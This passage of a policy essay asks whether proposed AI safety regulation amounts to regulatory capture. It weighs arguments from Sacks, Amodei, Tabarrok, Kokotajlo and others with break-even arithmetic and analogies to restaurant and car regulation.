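Even Sacks has been less certain about motive than his best-known post suggests. On the All-In podcast in March 2026, he said that Anthropic might be motivated by ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). If so, he and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous AI is, and we can't use the economics of capture to determine which of them is right.

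### How much safety would make up for capture?

Suppose that capture is certain. The rule can still prevent more harm than it costs, if it provides enough safety:

*required cut in the yearly risk = yearly cost of capture ÷ damage from a catastrophe*

Suppose, using invented figures, that capture costs the public $50 billion a year through higher prices and fewer choices, and that a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. A safety rule would then break even if it cut the yearly risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. The $50 billion is a high estimate. For comparison, Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026.

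Whether a rule can do that depends on how large the risk was to begin with:

| Yearly risk without the rule | Share of the risk the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | More than all of it, so the rule can't break even |
| 0.5% | All of it |
| 1% | Half |
| 3% | A sixth |
| 5% | A tenth |

Two people could agree that the labs wrote the rule for profit and that it will cost $50 billion a year. If one of them puts the yearly risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe at 0.1 percent, that person should oppose the rule, because even a perfect one would prevent only $10 billion of expected damage a year. The other, who puts the risk at 3 percent, should support a rule that removes a third of it, because that would prevent $100 billion a year.

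They might still agree about cheaper rules. A disclosure law with a total cost of $50 million a year would cover its cost if it cut the yearly risk by 1 in 200,000. Someone who put the yearly risk at 0.1 percent should support that law if it removed even a hundredth of the risk.

But capture can also reduce how much harm a rule prevents. Suppose the labs keep their $50 billion barrier but weaken the safety requirements, so the rule removes only a tenth of the 3 percent risk. It now prevents $30 billion of damage a year, and even the more worried person should oppose it. People who fear AI therefore have as much reason as anyone to care about capture. Entry-barrier capture raises the cost of a rule, while corrosive capture mainly lowers the benefit, and often the cost too. If the same weakened rule kept nobody out and cost only $1 billion, it would still be well worth having.

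An accelerationist can fairly object that this arithmetic will justify almost any rule if its supporters imagine a large enough catastrophe, and that nobody can measure a yearly risk of 3 percent. The second point is especially hard to answer, but an opponent of the rule also relies on a guess about the size of the risk.

A badly made rule could even increase the risk of catastrophe, and then the size of the catastrophe would not justify the rule. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* tells several stories of how this might happen, and predicts that more than one of the dynamics in them would appear if heavy regulation passed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also accepts that regulations often worsen the problem they are meant to solve, especially when the technology changes quickly, and he concludes that rules should be simple and impose no more burden than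 necessary.

### Would government make the danger worse?

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, accepts that AI companies put the world at risk but argues against regulation because he expects government to add to the danger. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so politicians have little reason to prevent it. They have much stronger reasons to build weapons before their rivals do and to grant favours to well-organised groups.

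He uses nuclear technology as an example. Governments regulated it strictly, but they also raced to build nuclear weapons while the civilian power industry stagnated. He expects the same with AI, where rules on private companies would not stop armies from using it for drones or governments from using it for propaganda and predictive policing.

His other main example is the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of a project before approving it. The environmental movement of the 1970s was very successful, but Tabarrok writes that the law now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for wind and solar farms, and that its procedures hurt a clean-energy startup much more than they hurt Shell. The example helps accelerationists because it shows that a law won by sincere campaigners can come to protect incumbents, even if the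 incumbents didn't write it.

But the same movement also produced the Clean Air Act, and American air became much cleaner under it despite the scrubber rule that pleased eastern coal producers. The environmental policy act controls whether a project may go ahead, while much of the Clean Air Act limits how much pollution comes out. So Tabarrok's example is a better argument against permits for AI models than against safety rules in general. He says himself that many AI proposals rely on permits.

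Tabarrok also doubts that legislators will understand what safety campaigners tell them. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Blumenthal quoted Altman's old warning that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

#### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was frustrated by the essay. He replied in a comment on Tabarrok's post that people who want regulation to prevent human extinction already know it often misfires, but want to try it anyway because they think the world is in even more danger without it.

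Another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, thought this was a poor way to argue. He said that someone who believes humanity is probably doomed should take extra care not to make things worse, because our best hope is that this belief is mistaken. He thought strict regulation could cause a catastrophe, either by leading to totalitarian government or because governments turned out to be worse than companies at making AI safe. People who put the risk of doom at 10 percent and people who put it above 80 percent might therefore no longer be natural allies. He also said he had seen hardly any serious writing on how capture could make extinction more likely.

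Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery, which often goes badly but can still make sense for a patient who will probably die without it. Ngo's best answer would be that this depends on how likely death is. Surgery is a good choice for a patient who has an 80 percent chance of dying without it, but it may be a terrible one if the chance is 10 percent. So the two men were again partly arguing about the size of the risk.

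Kokotajlo took capture seriously too. He recalled telling Ngo that it was the most likely outcome, and that it had made him question whether his own work was helping. He feared that labs would end up with rules that restrained everyone except the big companies that most needed restraining, which was part of why he left OpenAI. So he was selective about regulation. At a minimum, he wanted labs to tell the public what their internal systems can do, and to publish their reasons for believing those systems have the goals the labs intended. He also liked the idea of a complete pause, partly because a simple rule is harder to corrupt than a complicated one.

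This is the better part of Kokotajlo's reply. Tabarrok gives good reasons to distrust officials who decide which models may exist, but a duty to publish gives officials little to decide. Kokotajlo's minimum is close to what California later adopted in SB 53, although that law keeps assessments of internal use confidential.

Another commenter asked Tabarrok why, if governments think only as far as the next election, anyone should trust companies that think only as far as the next quarter. Tabarrok answered that companies can plan ahead better than governments. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. That's a good answer about damage to the owner's property, but the same farmer could still let fertiliser run into the river, where it harms other people. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would likewise fall on people other than the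 company's owners. Tabarrok admitted that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, and said the real question was whether government could be relied on to improve them.

Safety rules can also lead to deaths if they delay useful technology. Matthew Barnett, who joined the same discussion, pointed out that about 0.7 percent of the world's people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent nearly all those deaths, then for people who care mainly about humans alive today, a one-year pause must lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. Kokotajlo accepted that figure for people who think this way, but expected a well-timed pause to improve the odds by at least ten points. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10 percent, so he found it hard to see how any single measure could lower it by ten points, though he thought a pause might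 still lower it by 0.7.

### Who gains if there are no rules?

Yandle wrote about coalitions that want a rule, but a campaign against rules can also combine moral supporters, his "Baptists", with commercial ones. Some of these Baptists think that wide access to AI protects freedom, and others expect AI to cure diseases sooner. Many believe that America will be safer if it beats China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this last belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" because it holds that security requires giving up safety oversight, and argues that the belief is mistaken.

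The investors and labs that would save money are the bootleggers. Fortune (2024) noted that Andreessen's firm had invested billions of dollars in AI companies. The firm's website advertised an interview with Sacks by promising to expose "the regulatory capture playbook" (a16z, *David Sacks*, 2025). According to Fortune, both sides also spent heavily on the 2026 elections, with Anthropic giving $20 million to a group favouring regulation.

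The theory of capture favours neither side. Stigler and Olson expected a few organised companies with a lot at stake to beat a scattered public. The frontier labs are few and organised, and the people a catastrophe would hurt are about as scattered as a group can be. The theory therefore predicts that the labs will get the policy they want, but not whether they will want a barrier to entry or no rules at all.

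An accelerationist might answer that the companies an entry barrier hurts most don't exist yet, so they can't hire lobbyists. That's a real problem in most industries, but in AI, venture capital firms expect to own part of those future companies and already lobby for them. Future victims of an AI disaster also have campaigners, but nobody expects to make money by representing them. If anything, the theory gives slightly more reason to expect too few safety rules than too many.

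Since both sides have something to gain, anyone who makes a charge of capture should be able to say what would count against it. If a lab is supposed to want a barrier, it would count against the charge if:

- the lab supported a rule that cost it more than its smaller rivals;
- it asked for a larger exemption for newcomers when a smaller one was on offer;
- new competitors kept appearing at the same rate after the rule took effect;
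- independent experts who could examine the evidence also thought the rule was needed.

Anthropic passes the first of these tests on SB 53. Amodei also says it objected to the lower size threshold in SB 1047 and wants stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones. These points are evidence against the charge of capture, but they don't rule it out, since a lab could back a mild law now to win a stricter one later. But critics who explain away every such observation by proposing another hidden plan are no longer relying on evidence.

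The same applies to people who say that a16z opposes rules only to protect its investments. Their claim would be weaker if the firm backed a rule that cost its own companies money, or if economists with no investments in AI agreed that a particular bill would harm startups.

### Too powerful to distribute, or too powerful to centralise?

In August 2026 the dispute shifted from capture to power. The investor Gavin Baker said on the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Kahn reported that Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it personally.

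According to TechFeed, Baker then argued that society has only two ways to deal with a dangerous AI: treat it as too dangerous to spread and leave it to a few companies and politicians, or treat it as too dangerous to concentrate and spread it as widely as possible. He thought history gave little reason to bet on the goodwill of people with absolute power. Sacks agreed that AI was "too powerful to centralize". He cited Stigler, and said Anthropic understood capture very well because it had hired several of the Biden administration's AI officials.

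Amodei replied on 15 August that Baker had offered "a false choice". He wrote that courts can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than a mob does, and that institutions at their best replace the power of particular people with rules that apply to everyone. He also argued that AI concentrates power even without regulation, because models keep improving as developers use more computing power. In his view, open-weight models help a little but mostly move power to whoever owns the most chips.

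Amodei's best point is about chips. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but a company with a million chips can run about a thousand times as many copies of it as a company with a thousand. If the power of AI comes from running vast numbers of copies, giving everyone the same model doesn't make them equally powerful. The argument is weaker for ordinary uses, because a hospital or newspaper with its own copy no longer depends on a lab that could cut it off.

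The comparison with courts needs more support. Courts protect people because judges are independent, both sides can present their case, and the losing side can appeal. The Civil Aeronautics Board, also an institution, kept new competitors out for decades. An AI regulator would disperse power only if the law gave it the qualities that make courts work.

Sacks's side also has a good answer about government, which is that an agency able to block any powerful model gives that power to every future president, including ones its founders would fear. A government might want that power so it can use AI for propaganda or predictive policing, which are Tabarrok's examples. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks ordinary people distrust governments as well as companies, so a new agency may not reassure them.

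But without regulation that says who may use the most capable models, the labs will decide. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but still objects to letting a few private companies choose who can work on frontier AI. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with them.

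*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) put more of the blame on regulation. It argued that the licensing ideas of Anderljung and colleagues would make a few companies permanently dominant and give them the power over public opinion that LeCun also feared. This is a serious objection to a licence that bans open-weight models. In July 2026 Amodei said that he did not support such a ban and that protecting labs from competition "has never been my goal", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). But he wanted tighter controls on authoritarian governments' access to chips. If power goes to whoever owns the chips, as he says, those controls will also concentrate power, though in countries he trusts more.

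TechFeed reports that Baker thought the argument was already over because nearly every major company except Anthropic had signed a letter by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supporting open models. This is an odd argument from someone worried about capture, since Stigler would have looked harder at a policy that almost a whole industry supported. Nvidia also sells the chips that open models run on.

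If AI is too powerful to centralise, it is harder to argue that its risk is close to zero. If a government or company could use AI to dominate everyone else, AI can do enormous harm in the wrong hands, and wide distribution will put it in some of those hands. Sacks could reply that he fears tyranny more than accidents or terrorists, and that a free society can defend itself if everyone has the same tools. Amodei doubts that open models necessarily give defenders the advantage. Whether they do is partly a technical question, and the answer could differ between software, which people can patch quickly, and a new disease, which may spread before anyone has a vaccine.

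### Restaurants and carmakers

Kahn answered Sacks by comparing AI regulation to restaurant regulation. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who likes to say that a sandwich shop in San Francisco has to obey more rules than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn thought this was still true of federal law. Restaurant rules probably keep some restaurants from opening, and big chains can comply more easily and have more political influence. But San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and Kahn thinks the public is clearly better off with food safety laws.

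Restaurant inspections show that safety rules don't have to destroy competition, and that a rule can favour large companies a little and still be worth having. They're a weaker guide to frontier AI, because training a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant, and no restaurant chain is big enough to control the health department. Inspectors have also seen thousands of cases of food poisoning, so they know which rules work, while an AI regulator would have to prevent disasters that have not happened yet.

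Kahn's other example, the car industry, is closer to AI because it has a few large companies and high costs of entry. He says regulation isn't the main reason for its concentration. The usual reply is that a "DMV for AI" would create queues, which Sacks thinks would give China an advantage. Kahn answered that China already has stricter laws than America on labelling AI-generated content. That's true but doesn't fully answer the objection, since a label takes much less time than a safety test.

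Sacks himself doesn't seem to think the danger of capture rules out all oversight. After Hassabis proposed an industry self-regulator, Sacks set out five conditions that would let it avoid capture, according to StationLM's *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*. He would have had little reason to do so if he thought capture was inevitable.

Another response is to delay the strictest rules without giving up on them. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the ability to regulate it well if that becomes necessary. This should appeal to anyone worried about capture, because officials would gain their own expertise before they had any licences to hand out. But waiting works only if the government notices the danger in time, and it can't do that unless it requires labs to disclose what their models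 can do.
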